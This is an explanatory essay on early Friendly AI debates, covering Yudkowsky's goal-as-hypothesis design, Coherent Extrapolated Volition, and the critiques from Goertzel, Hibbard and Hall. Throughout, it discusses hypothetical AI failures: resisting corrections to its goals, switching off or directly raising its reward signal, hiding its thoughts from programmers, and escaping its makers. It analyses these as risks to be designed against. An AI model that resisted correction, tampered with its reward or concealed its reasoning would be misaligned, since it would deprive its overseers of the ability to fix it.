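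This last AI starts with the same absurd idea of love as the first one, so its improvement doesn't come from better content. Yudkowsky therefore ranked content below the other two problems. He thought programmers would almost certainly make mistakes, but that an AI that wanted to correct them could recover from all but the irreversible ones.

He guessed that acquisition was harder than structure in absolute terms, but expected AI research to solve most of it, because a machine clever enough to be dangerous must already be able to learn difficult concepts. Ordinary AI research would not, however, give the machine the goal of learning Friendliness.

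He also thought this structure was more manageable in size. Human genes hold a limited amount of information, yet they build the hippocampus, a part of the brain that records a lifetime of memories. Similarly, a limited design might take in any amount of moral knowledge.

Most of that knowledge would come from the programmers, who would answer the AI's questions about real and hypothetical decisions and explain their reasons. Yudkowsky thought that a teacher who relied on gut instinct might end up with the same AI as an expert would. He emphasised "might" because the AI would need some strong ideas beforehand about which lessons to absorb. The demands on the AI would also rise as it grew. According to *Creating Friendly AI*, it must be capable of open-ended discovery of Friendliness by the time a sudden jump in its intelligence is even remotely possible.

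Yudkowsky had a provisional view of the content, which he called volition-based Friendliness. The AI should not cause involuntary pain, death or alteration, and should try to fulfil people's requests. This leaves the people concerned to decide many questions about what is good. In 2002, answering questions about the document, he described this view as merely the best model of morality he had been able to come up with.

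### Goals as hypotheses

An AI that is certain of its supergoals will resist any change to them, as the AI in the car factory resisted the switch from green paint to red. To accept correction, it must be able to doubt its goals.

Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should treat its supergoals as possibly mistaken or incomplete hypotheses about what is really Friendly. He called this external reference semantics. The AI then has a reason to listen to the programmers, because what they say is evidence about whether its supergoals are right.

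He worked out how strong such evidence could be, using the question of whether curiosity leads to discoveries. The AI starts out 90 per cent sure that it does not. It imagines 100,000 possible worlds:

- In 10,000 of them curiosity does lead to discoveries, and in 9,000 of these the programmer says so.
- In the other 90,000 it does not, but in 9 of these the programmer mistakenly says that it does.

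If the AI hears the programmer say that curiosity leads to discoveries, it must be in one of the 9,009 worlds where that happens. The probability that the statement is true is

9,000 / (9,000 + 9) ≈ 0.999,

so one sentence takes the AI from 10 per cent to 99.9. Yudkowsky applied the same method to statements about what is Friendly.

The result depends almost entirely on the figure of 9. If the programmer made the mistake in 9,000 of the 90,000 worlds, the probability would rise only to a half. The AI believes that the programmers are so reliable mainly because they told it so. Yudkowsky saw the circularity and replied that the AI can test their reliability. That works for curiosity, since the AI can try it and count the discoveries, but less well for Friendliness, because the AI needs some standard of Friendliness to check the results against.

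Hibbard raised this difficulty during the 2003 exchange. Someone had defended the Institute's guidelines as being about minds that derive their own values, and Hibbard replied that values can only be derived from values. He recorded this reply in *SIAI critique*, a web page that links to the main messages.

Yudkowsky had already conceded much of this. He wrote that an AI needs some correct content at the start to find the rest, and that some circularity may be unavoidable when a goal system judges itself. He had also called the content that people argue about "the icing on the cake". That may describe the finer points of ethics, but not the first few values, which determine what the AI will accept as a correction.

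He also warned that if certain events raise and lower the weight of each goal, and the designers merely call these weights probabilities, the AI may start pursuing those events.

### Unity of will

If a designer cannot control a machine that rewrites itself, the alternative is for both to want the same thing. Yudkowsky explained this "unity of will" with the example of a sorting algorithm, a procedure for putting data in order. If a programmer gives the AI a fast algorithm and somebody later swaps it for a slow one, the AI will restore the fast one, or reinvent it if the records are gone. The programmer merely thought of the improvement first and did not impose it on the AI. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat moral features and safeguards the same way. He considered any subgoal unstable if the AI would never have produced it unaided.

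A rule against hiding things from the programmers shows how this might work. An AI that thinks its goals may be faulty wants the programmers to find the faults, which they cannot do if it conceals its thoughts. It can also infer that if a later version of itself becomes convinced that it should hide something, the cause is more likely to be a malfunction than a good reason. The AI therefore has grounds to help build a safeguard that its future self cannot switch off.

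Agreement about goals is harder than agreement about sorting, at least for humans. If John Doe says that his philosophy is "Look out for John Doe", Sally Smith will hear a recommendation to look out for Sally Smith. They can hold the same philosophy and still want opposite things. An AI with no special regard for itself would not have this problem, which is why Yudkowsky expected it to accept safeguards on itself. His own plan depends on the same absence of human selfishness that he first raised as an objection to other people's plans.

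Yet the plan asks programmers to put themselves in the machine's place, which risks anthropomorphism. Yudkowsky admitted that a programmer who asks "What would I decide?" will give a human answer, and that one who asks "What would I decide if I were a Friendly AI?" can justify almost anything. He suggested that the programmer instead imagine that the only way to get a Friendly AI is to turn himself into it, and ask whether he would still make the decision. This test may expose a dishonest reason for the decision, but an honest programmer can still imagine the machine wrongly.

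Yudkowsky wanted the AI to agree with an idealised altruistic human rather than share the will of its actual programmers. He left open how to define such a human.

### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

In 2004 Yudkowsky tried to give a definition in a paper called "Coherent Extrapolated Volition". It starts with a person who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. He picks box A, but the diamond is in box B, so there is a clear sense in which he wants B. Yudkowsky called this his volition, and extended the idea to cases where a person lacks wisdom rather than facts. Roughly, a person's extrapolated volition is what he would want if he knew more, thought faster and were more the person he wished to be. The AI would work this out for humanity as a whole and act where people's extrapolated wishes agree.

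Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, illustrate the idea with Bob Jones, who often has a strong desire to kill all Martians but deeply aspires to be nonviolent. His extrapolated volition does not include killing them. Goertzel preferred a simpler method, which looks for a compact and consistent set of values close to those people already hold. This method would also exclude killing Martians, because the wish is presumably rare. If most people hated Martians and wished they didn't, the two methods could produce opposite results.

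The paper marked a change of emphasis. The AI proposed in 2001 was to learn about Friendliness from its programmers, who had no finished account of what the word referred to. In 2004 Yudkowsky tried to specify exactly what the AI should find out and whose wishes counted, which partly answered Hibbard's complaint about undefined terms. His definition describes a calculation whose result nobody knows in advance, rather than a list of values. He wrote that Friendly AI also required a solution to the older problem of keeping a well-specified goal constant while the machine modified itself.

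### Goertzel's "Thoughts on AI Morality"

Two years earlier, Ben Goertzel had questioned whether that was possible. He had praised *Creating Friendly AI* but disagreed with its central design. He was building an AI system called Novamente, which he hoped would reach general intelligence and then improve itself, so he had to decide what values to give it. In his May 2002 essay "Thoughts on AI Morality", he asked which moral systems were likely to last among such machines, and how designers could produce one they approved of (Goertzel, 2002).

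He largely accepted the diagnosis. Human cultures share the same biology and still differ enormously in their moral rules, so he thought it would be "bizarre and foolish" to expect an AI built on other principles to share the moral rules of the modern West. He traced human selfishness to evolution and thought that an AI could in theory do without it. A copy of a human brain would start with human values, including the bad ones. A population of evolving programs might become compassionate if their breeders rewarded compassion. But he was mainly interested in engineered AI, where designers would have to supply the values.

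Goertzel distinguished basic values from derived ones. Nearly all humans value human life, but they derive different rules from this about capital punishment and abortion. A value that is basic for one kind of mind may be derived for another. An AI that values life in general might treat human life as a special case, much as people treat the lives of cows.

He then asked which basic values a programmer could put into an AI directly. Values such as creating new patterns, knowing a diverse set of patterns, and preserving old ones that have proved useful were easy because a program can measure them mathematically. Others were hard because they involve life or happiness, and a newly built AI has no concept of either. By the time it has formed these concepts, its mind may be too complicated for anyone to find them and connect them to its goals.

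Novamente's design followed this division. Its PleasureNode did roughly the job of pleasure signals in the brain, and the system's simplest goal was to keep this node satisfied. Goertzel wired it to respond to the easy values. For the hard ones, once the system's senses could recognise living things and happy people, teachers would raise its pleasure when it was near them. This resembles Hibbard's reward for human happiness, except that human teachers deliver the reward.

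Goertzel also reported that, in practice, his early prototypes needed a basic goal of keeping themselves healthy. They had to know immediately that using up all their memory was bad, and could not be left to work this out from the welfare of other beings. He thought designers might be able to remove this goal later. Under Yudkowsky's design, programmers could instead tell a young AI that staying healthy leads to Friendliness and that it will understand why when it is older.

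Goertzel's main objection to Yudkowsky came from his "dual network" theory, in which a mind's concepts form a hierarchy and the more abstract ones largely control those below. Friendliness to humans is a fairly specific value, so he thought Yudkowsky had placed it too high. He argued that self-modification would push the AI's values towards the natural order, and that "a total upheaval" would probably sweep Friendliness aside. He therefore wanted to put abstract values at the top and teach the AI to derive "be good to humans" from them. Even then, he gave the hard values no more than "a prayer of survival", and he said repeatedly that all of this was speculation.

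A weakness of Goertzel's solution is that the values he expected to last longest do the least to protect people. An AI that values new and diverse patterns might decide to make more interesting ones out of the material in human bodies. Goertzel relied on compassion to prevent this, but an AI cannot be compassionate until it recognises happiness, which he thought too hard to program.

Yudkowsky (2002) sent *Ben's _Thoughts on AI Morality_*, a partial reply to Goertzel, to the SL4 list on 6 May. He thought that Goertzel had confused the way categories contain one another with the way events lead to one another. A specific aim can be the ultimate reason for pursuing more general ones, as when a musician practises general skills for years to play one piece at her sister's wedding. Yudkowsky pointed out that most goals involve categories of middling abstraction, such as "chair" rather than "furniture",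 because these are the easiest to picture and act on. He thought that much of Friendliness was at this level for humans, and that an AI could come to see it the same way. He saw no great difficulty even with a very abstract goal, as long as programmer feedback and links to concrete cases kept it anchored.

### Whether the goal would survive

Goertzel had a better objection, which doesn't depend on the dual network. In *Novamente goal system*, a draft posted in March, Goertzel (2002) supposed that an AI makes a small mistake while modifying itself and becomes slightly worse at judging what is Friendly. It uses this poorer judgement to guide the next modification, and the errors may grow. The AI might not notice, because the meaning of a concept depends on its relations to everything else in the mind, and those relations can change even if the part labelled "Friendliness" looks the same.

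Yudkowsky usually answered that a Friendly AI would not want to change its goal, because it would foresee that a less Friendly successor would do less Friendly things. This answer covers deliberate changes but not accidental ones. In May, Goertzel compared goal systems with the weather, where confident intuitions about stability had turned out to be wrong, and suggested waiting until there were AIs about as clever as chimpanzees to experiment on. Yudkowsky replied that an AI is a mind making choices, and that someone who sees only random drift will overlook the forces that make it more than random.

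A simple model shows what they disagreed about. Let e be the error in the AI's idea of Friendliness. Suppose that each round of self-modification adds one unit of error, always in the same direction, and that the AI finds and removes a share k of the error it already had. After the next round the error is

(1 − k) × e + 1.

If k is zero, the error reaches 100 units after 100 rounds and keeps growing, but if k is 0.2, it levels off at 1 / 0.2 = 5 units. Yudkowsky in effect expected k to be well above zero, and Goertzel doubted it.

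Good intentions alone cannot make k positive, because the AI would be using its faulty idea of Friendliness to look for the fault. It has to compare the idea with something outside itself. Yudkowsky's AI does this when it treats its programmers' statements as evidence. Goertzel tentatively made a similar suggestion, that an AI that kept dealing with Friendly humans might keep a human idea of Friendliness, just as people who talk to each other keep using words the same way. Both remedies depend on the AI continuing to value human opinion, and neither helps if five units of error are already too many.

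Yudkowsky had worried about the stability of his design before Goertzel wrote. In a passage quoted on a mailing list in September 2000, Yudkowsky noted that the best way to play chess is the same for a friendly machine and a hostile one. An AI would therefore keep enriching its practical skills while the Friendliness at the top stayed "crystalline and brittle". In a thread with Yudkowsky on the Extropians list, a correspondent named Samantha observed that living things do not come with a hand-crafted top-level goal, and she doubted that anyone knew whether such a goal would hold.

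Yudkowsky had his own objection to systems that learn from reward, and it applies to Novamente. In another discussion on SL4, he argued that a simple reward-learning system would switch off its reward mechanism as soon as it could modify itself, because a mechanism that changes the system's current goals can only do harm by the standard of those goals. A participant replied that he was assuming a crude design. Novamente might escape this failure, because satisfying the PleasureNode was itself a goal, but it would then have a reason to raise the signal directly and ignore its teachers.

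Goertzel and Yudkowsky agreed on more than their argument suggests. Both wanted designers to choose an AI's values deliberately, thought fixed rules would fail, and expected to teach the AI much of its morality. They disagreed about whether everything should derive from a single supergoal, and about how likely self-modification was to destroy Friendliness. By Goertzel's account, Yudkowsky considered this fairly unlikely, while Goertzel considered it extremely likely but admitted that nobody had a theory for calculating the probability.

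In 2012 Goertzel, still doubtful, wrote with Pitt that no method was likely to guarantee Friendliness, though some could improve the odds. They suggested teaching ethics in stages suited to the AI's development, keeping early self-improvement slow with people closely involved, and giving the AI a stable, hierarchical goal system. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), Goertzel said he was not persuaded by the orthogonality thesis, which was part of Bostrom's argument. This fits his belief in 2002 that some values come more naturally to advanced machines than others. But he did not think that kindness to humans was one of them, so his doubts about the thesis meant more work for designers.

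## Whether the criticism was fair to the rival proposals

Hibbard and Goertzel published their plans under their own names, so anyone can compare those plans with Yudkowsky's account of them. His descriptions of his original targets are harder to check, because he didn't name most of the people he argued with in 2001. To be fair to them, he would have to describe views that somebody actually held, and give reasons against those views as well as explain where they came from. His own plan should also be free of the fault. Even if his criticism met these conditions, a proposal might not depend on the human emotions its supporters attributed to machines.

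### The unnamed opponents

In the chapter "Beyond Anthropomorphism", Yudkowsky twice wrote out a conversation with a critic called "Somebody". Both conversations are templates, with blanks for details such as the human behaviour in question, which suggests that he had met the same argument about many traits. But readers can't check what these critics said, or whether any of them had a better argument than the one he gave them.

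The chapter also criticizes a list of film clichés, such as the AI that follows spoken English perfectly but comically misreads its mission, and the good AI that turns evil and instantly acquires every negative human emotion. Yudkowsky thought two of the clichés were fairly realistic: that a newborn AI could take over the world's computer network in five minutes, and that a spaceship's computer could beat any of the crew at chess. The list describes bad films well, but screenwriters need a plot and weren't proposing ways to build a safe machine.

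The views probably had real supporters. Yudkowsky based the document's frequently asked questions on those he had often heard on mailing lists over the years. When he announced the draft on the Extropians list in April 2001, he asked readers to check these questions before commenting, because the Institute had already heard quite a few of them. He did not say who had asked them. He was more specific when he was answering a published text, such as the computer scientist Bill Joy's 2000 proposal that humanity give up certain dangerous technologies.

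Published work on making machines moral was also available. Yudkowsky's reading list includes two web pages listed as specifically about Friendly AI: "Ethics for Machines", by the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall, and "Ethics for Transhumans", a criticism of it by Peter Voss. Hall's bibliography includes academic work, such as James Gips's "Towards the Ethical Robot", from a 1995 collection, and a forthcoming paper on artificial moral agents by Colin Allen and two colleagues. Yudkowsky discussed none of these works in the chapter on anthropomorphism.

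### Hall's conscience for machines

In *Ethics for Machines*, Hall (2000) compared morality with language. He thought humans inherit brain structures that prepare them to learn a moral code, much as they learn a grammar, while their culture supplies the particular rules. A rule spreads if groups that follow it prosper, even when each member would do better breaking it.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that each member of a group of ten can pay 3 units to produce 1 unit for everybody in the group, including the payer. Anyone who pays is 2 units worse off than if they hadn't, so self-interest advises against it. But if all ten pay, each ends up with

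10 × 1 − 3 = 7

units, while a group in which nobody pays gets nothing. Hall thought that evolution had given people a moral sense that can make them pay in such cases, against both self-interest and common sense.

He did not expect intelligence alone to give machines this moral sense. He counted governments and corporations as machines because they run on rules, and he pointed out that corporations are growing in power without anything like a conscience. He called it blatantly stupid to build "superhuman sociopaths", machines more powerful than people and as lacking in conscience as corporations. He also rejected special instructions to favour humans, because machines cleverer than their makers would find loopholes in them or reprogram themselves. He wanted people to understand their own moral sense in enough technical detail to build something like it into machines.

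A year before *Creating Friendly AI*, Hall had argued that human morality depends on an evolved faculty and that designers should deliberately build one into machines. Yudkowsky's circle knew Hall's paper. According to the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology non-profit, its chairman, Drexler, strongly recommended the paper (Foresight Institute, *"Ethics for Machines" paper*). So Yudkowsky was unfair to Hall when he suggested in 2001 that anthropomorphism might dominate the debate simply because nobody had offered an analysis without it.

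Hall did sometimes write as if machines would have human reactions, as when he predicted that machines as clever as people would "thank us" for their consciences. But he expected this because they would see that agents who are intelligent but not all-knowing need morality, so his argument doesn't depend on their gratitude. It depends more on machines having self-interest for a conscience to restrain. Yudkowsky thought that an engineered AI would have no selfishness to restrain. Even without selfishness, a machine may compete for resources because its goal requires them, and a conscience could help restrain it.

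The more serious problem with Hall's argument is that a code can help a society of machines without protecting humans. In the example, the ten members could be machines that share generously with one another and take whatever they need from everyone else. Hall expected moral codes to become more inclusive as groups found advantages in trade and security, as long as competition for resources was not too great. That condition might not hold for a superintelligence that could use all the available matter and energy.

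### Voss's criticism and Hall's complaint

In the summary of *Critique of Josh Hall's 'Ethics for Machines'*, Voss objected that Hall had rejected the possibility of deriving morality by reason. He also accused Hall of wrongly condemning self-interest and common sense, and of overlooking how much morality depends on high-level intelligence and consciousness. He thought Hall's implied goal, the dynamism of the group, was neither clearly defined nor justified. This last objection is a good one, since a code that makes a society numerous and powerful isn't necessarily good.

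None of this requires a machine to feel anything. Voss's confidence in reason is closer to Yudkowsky's teenage belief that superintelligence must bring "supermorality". A designer who relied on it to make an AI kind would be wrongly assuming that intelligence determines what a mind wants, but could make this mistake without imagining that the machine had human emotions. The charge of anthropomorphism therefore fits Voss poorly, and Hall only in part.

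Hall later had reason to feel misunderstood. Michael Anissimov, whom he associated with the Singularity Institute, had written that Hall seemed to expect superintelligence to acquire a good morality "without any real work". Hall replied in *Superhuman psychopaths*, on the Foresight Institute's site, that his key point had always been that people must design and build the machines' consciences. His 2000 paper supports him. In it, he considered letting machines evolve consciences on their own, but objected that most societies of AIs would die off before some stumbled on a moral code that worked.

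Anissimov's reading was less unreasonable as a response to Hall's later work. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his book *Beyond AI*, Hall suggested that people have become better by becoming smarter and that AIs, free of humanity's animal heritage, will evolve to be better still. He also wrote in his reply to Anissimov that building AIs with better consciences than humans looks "depressingly easy", whereas Yudkowsky never thought it would be easy.

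They also disagreed about where morality belongs in a machine. Hall described conscience as a separate module of the human mind and said that no amount of general intelligence would produce its effect. Yudkowsky wrote in a comment under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI." He wanted an AI whose other goals all derived from Friendliness, so a conscience would have nothing to hold back. This is an engineering disagreement, and knowing which human instincts mislead people about machines does not settle it.

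### Explaining a belief and refuting it

Yudkowsky traced stories about AI to evolved human instincts. Such an explanation can discredit an intuition without showing that it is false. Someone who expects a machine to resent orders only because humans do could still be right.

Probabilities make the difference clearer. Suppose that, leaving intuition aside, there is a 10 per cent chance that a certain machine will resent orders. If intuition were a good guide, people might expect resentment 90 per cent of the time when it was real and 10 per cent of the time when it wasn't. The fact that they expected it would then raise the probability to

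(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5.

But if their instincts make them expect resentment 90 per cent of the time whether or not it is real, the probability remains

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.1.

Explaining the instinct is therefore a reason to lower the estimate from 50 per cent back to 10, but lowering it further requires evidence about the machine.

Yudkowsky usually supplied a separate argument that would need an answer even if the people who disagreed with him had no anthropomorphic instincts. He considered what an AI would gain or lose by giving itself an instinct to retaliate, what function pain serves, and how cooperation depends on the balance of power. His treatment of rebellion is much less developed, because it mostly explains why humans rebel and does not consider a machine that resists its makers for reasons of its own.

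Yudkowsky's discussion of Joy's proposal is a better model. He first argued that no "we" exists that could stop the whole world from developing AI, because computers would keep getting cheaper until a country or group that ignored a ban could build it. He then asked why people kept proposing a ban. He thought that people feel tense about any risk until they feel in control of it, and would rather flinch away from a danger than steer past it. A reader can reject this psychological explanation and still accept the first argument.

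He treated proposed laws to make AI safe in much the same way. He said that the many mandatory design features he had heard proposed all involved something "unbreakable" or "nonremovable", and he thought people get a psychological boost from anything so absolute. But he also made the practical objection that no court could verify whether an AI was really Friendly. Similarly, a law might require programmers to write modular code, built from well-separated parts, but someone who didn't understand the idea would write code that only looked modular. This practical objection applies equally to rules proposed by people who don't anthropomorphize AI.

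### Human models in Yudkowsky's own plan

Yudkowsky himself used humans as a standard. Near the end of *Creating Friendly AI*, he wrote that the AI must handle any problem "as well and as altruistically as a human". He also told programmers that they could acquire the skills and mindset they needed only by trying to become a Friendly AI themselves. He admitted that this sounded a little mystical, since no human could become an AI without completely changing how their mind works, but he predicted that the best programmers would at some point seriously try.

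His defence was that aiming for "unity of will" between human and machine isn't a "license for anthropomorphism". Programmers can still go wrong by reasoning from their human selves, and it is up to them to learn not to.

This defence works when designers study humans to decide what the machine should do. An architect who bases a door's height on the human body isn't assuming that doors are like people. Friendliness is meant to benefit humans, so its designers have to know what humans value. But anthropomorphism is a risk whenever designers use a human to predict what the machine will do. Yudkowsky made such a prediction when he said that a programmer who had shed most of her adversarial attitude should reach "precisely the same conclusions" about safeguards as a Friendly AI of equal intelligence. The programmer can't confirm this prediction by examining her own conclusions.

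Yudkowsky's account of self-deception raises a further difficulty for trying to become Friendly. A programmer who sincerely believes that she has become Friendly could be making the same mistake as the would-be chief in that account, who honestly overestimated himself. Yudkowsky trusted introspection because people's own minds are the only ones in which they can watch a long series of decisions build up. Even if that is true, people can see their decisions clearly and still misjudge their motives.

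### Proposals restated without human emotion

Someone who made an anthropomorphic mistake could often correct it and keep the proposal. A designer can install rules as limits on a device that has no wish to break them. Salib and Goldstein's machines honour contracts because trade helps them achieve their goals. Hibbard had already defined love as a reward that engineers build in. He separated human from machine motives again in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), where he wrote that people must accept the competitive motives they evolved with but can design the motives of machines. The case for upbringing can rest on what a machine learns from human examples, without assuming that it has a child's feelings.

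Hall made a similar move. In a later lecture with the same title as his paper, *Ethics for Machines*, Hall looked for what he called invariants, one of which was that an agent is better off with a longer planning horizon. He took the example from early chess programs. On the usual scale, a pawn is worth 1 point and a queen 9. A program that looks only one move ahead will use its queen to take a defended pawn, because it sees a gain of 1. If it looked one move further, it would see its opponent take the queen, for a net loss of

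9 − 1 = 8.

This applies to any agent with a goal, whatever it feels. But foresight makes an agent prudent rather than kind. A machine that plans far ahead might keep its promises because it expects to need partners later, or it might spend years preparing for when it no longer needs them.

### Giving a machine a human nature

A bolder response is to build human emotions into the machine. Blake, Stahl and Fairweather argue in *Robot Ethics* that "Friendly AI" won't work, but they agree with Yudkowsky that a machine without humanity's evolutionary history is unlikely to share human goals. They argue that values come from an agent's nature, so a directive such as sympathy for humanity may conflict with an alien mind's other goals, and an AI that can rewrite itself will probably discard it. They would therefore give the machine a nature like ours. It would be a social being that people treat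 as an equal, and they think it should have no more trouble being good than humans do.

The charge of anthropomorphism doesn't apply to Blake and colleagues' plan, because they want designers to make machines like humans and don't expect the resemblance by default. Yudkowsky had always allowed that deliberate design could produce complex human traits.

Blake and colleagues' criticism of Yudkowsky is weaker, because it treats Friendliness as an addition to a mind that already has its own goals. Yudkowsky wanted Friendliness to be the only supergoal, so if designers succeeded, the AI would have no earlier goals to conflict with it. If they failed and the AI picked up other goals, Blake and colleagues could be right about which would survive. Goertzel had a similar fear.

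Whether a human nature would be safer is a separate question. From long experience, people know many of the ways human minds fail, and they know much less about how a mind with a single supergoal would fail. On the other hand, a copy of a human mind with a few parts missing might have human ambition without the instincts that limit it. Equality would also be hard to maintain with a machine that became far more capable than people.

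Even a perfect copy might not be reassuring. Hall observed that individual humans, such as Hitler, Stalin and Mao, controlled the most murderous governments of the twentieth century, and that Western democracies, which he thought ran more like autonomous machines, were much less evil. The comparison is crude, because democracies have human leaders too, but it suggests that ordinary human nature does badly with unchecked power. Blake and colleagues admitted that their plan offered no guarantee, and remarked that we shouldn't expect more of ourselves than of God.

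Yudkowsky's answer to people who wanted humanlike machines was to build selfless ones first. He thought it much easier to turn a selfless AI into a selfish one than the reverse, and that Friendly AIs could later help people experiment with humanlike emotions and step in if something went wrong. This is sensible caution, because it leaves the step that is harder to undo until last. But it assumes that designers can build a selfless AI, and if they can't, Blake and colleagues' plan may be one of the few left.

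### The same charge against warnings about AI

Sceptics later turned the charge of anthropomorphism against people who warned about AI. The best known of these sceptics is the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose work on language Hall had drawn on. Pinker argued that people who predict machines will seize power are projecting the psychology of domineering men onto intelligence. In his view, intelligence doesn't give a mind any wish to dominate.

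Yudkowsky had said nearly the same about rebellious machines in 2001, but he wrote that he was not arguing that "we have nothing to worry about", only that Hollywood had trained people to worry about the wrong things. Neither his traffic-control AI nor Omohundro's chess robot does harm because it wants to dominate anyone. To answer these examples, a sceptic has to show that machines won't have goals like theirs or won't have the power to pursue them, not just that machines lack ambition.

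Pinker's criticism is fairer when applied to warnings that don't explain the machine's motive, such as Vinge's thought experiment about a prisoner with slow-thinking masters. The thought experiment gives a good reason to think that a fast mind could escape, but it relies on readers' own dislike of prison to suggest that a machine would want to. A supporter of Vinge can supply a goal that the machine could pursue better outside, so that the argument no longer depends on how prisoners feel.

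### How Allen and Yudkowsky judged the work

Colin Allen, who had worked on artificial moral agents since about 2000, commented on Yudkowsky's later chapter, *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, rather than the 2001 text. He accepted its general warnings about choosing the wrong goal and trusting a system in conditions where it had not been tested. But he compared them to a stockbroker's advice to buy low and sell high, which is correct but of no practical use. Yudkowsky had written that programmers need only the mathematics of probability to build an AI that discovers the orbits of the planets. Allen asked whether the same mathematics could discover a "nice" AI, and if not, why not.

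Allen also complained that the chapter, which appeared in 2012, cited nothing more recent than 2004. Others had since proposed specific designs for well-behaved machines, and he wanted to know whether Yudkowsky thought any of them were on the right track. The same criticism applies to the 2001 document, in which Yudkowsky listed Hall and Voss as reading but argued with "Somebody" instead. Allen thought the details mattered because different approaches would carry different dangers. A machine that reasons explicitly from principles may fail differently from one that learns its behaviour, and military robots carry different risks from self-driving cars.

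Yudkowsky's side could make a similar complaint about Allen. In *The Future of Moral Machines*, Allen (2011) wrote that the techno-optimists among the Singularitarians believe superhuman machines "will be essentially friendly to human beings". Yudkowsky had believed something like this as a teenager, but by 2011 he had spent years arguing against it.

Yudkowsky had also become dissatisfied with his own early work. When he circulated his draft chapter on AI and global risk in June 2006, he called it the new standard introduction to Friendly AI and asked people who linked to *Creating Friendly AI* to link to the chapter instead. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalled realising that he had failed to change his plans for six years, and that he had to stop and say "I'm not ready" and "I don't know how to do this yet".

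Readers of that essay still wanted some of what critics had asked for in 2003. One wrote that Yudkowsky should at least define "Friendly" formally before anyone took his pronouncements seriously. The AI researcher Shane Legg thought that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things, and would finish after somebody else had built a powerful AI. Yudkowsky replied that Friendliness and AI were a single problem, because working on Friendliness meant working on AI with the unstable designs ruled out.

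His doubts concerned his solution much more than his diagnosis, which he repeated in the 2006 draft.
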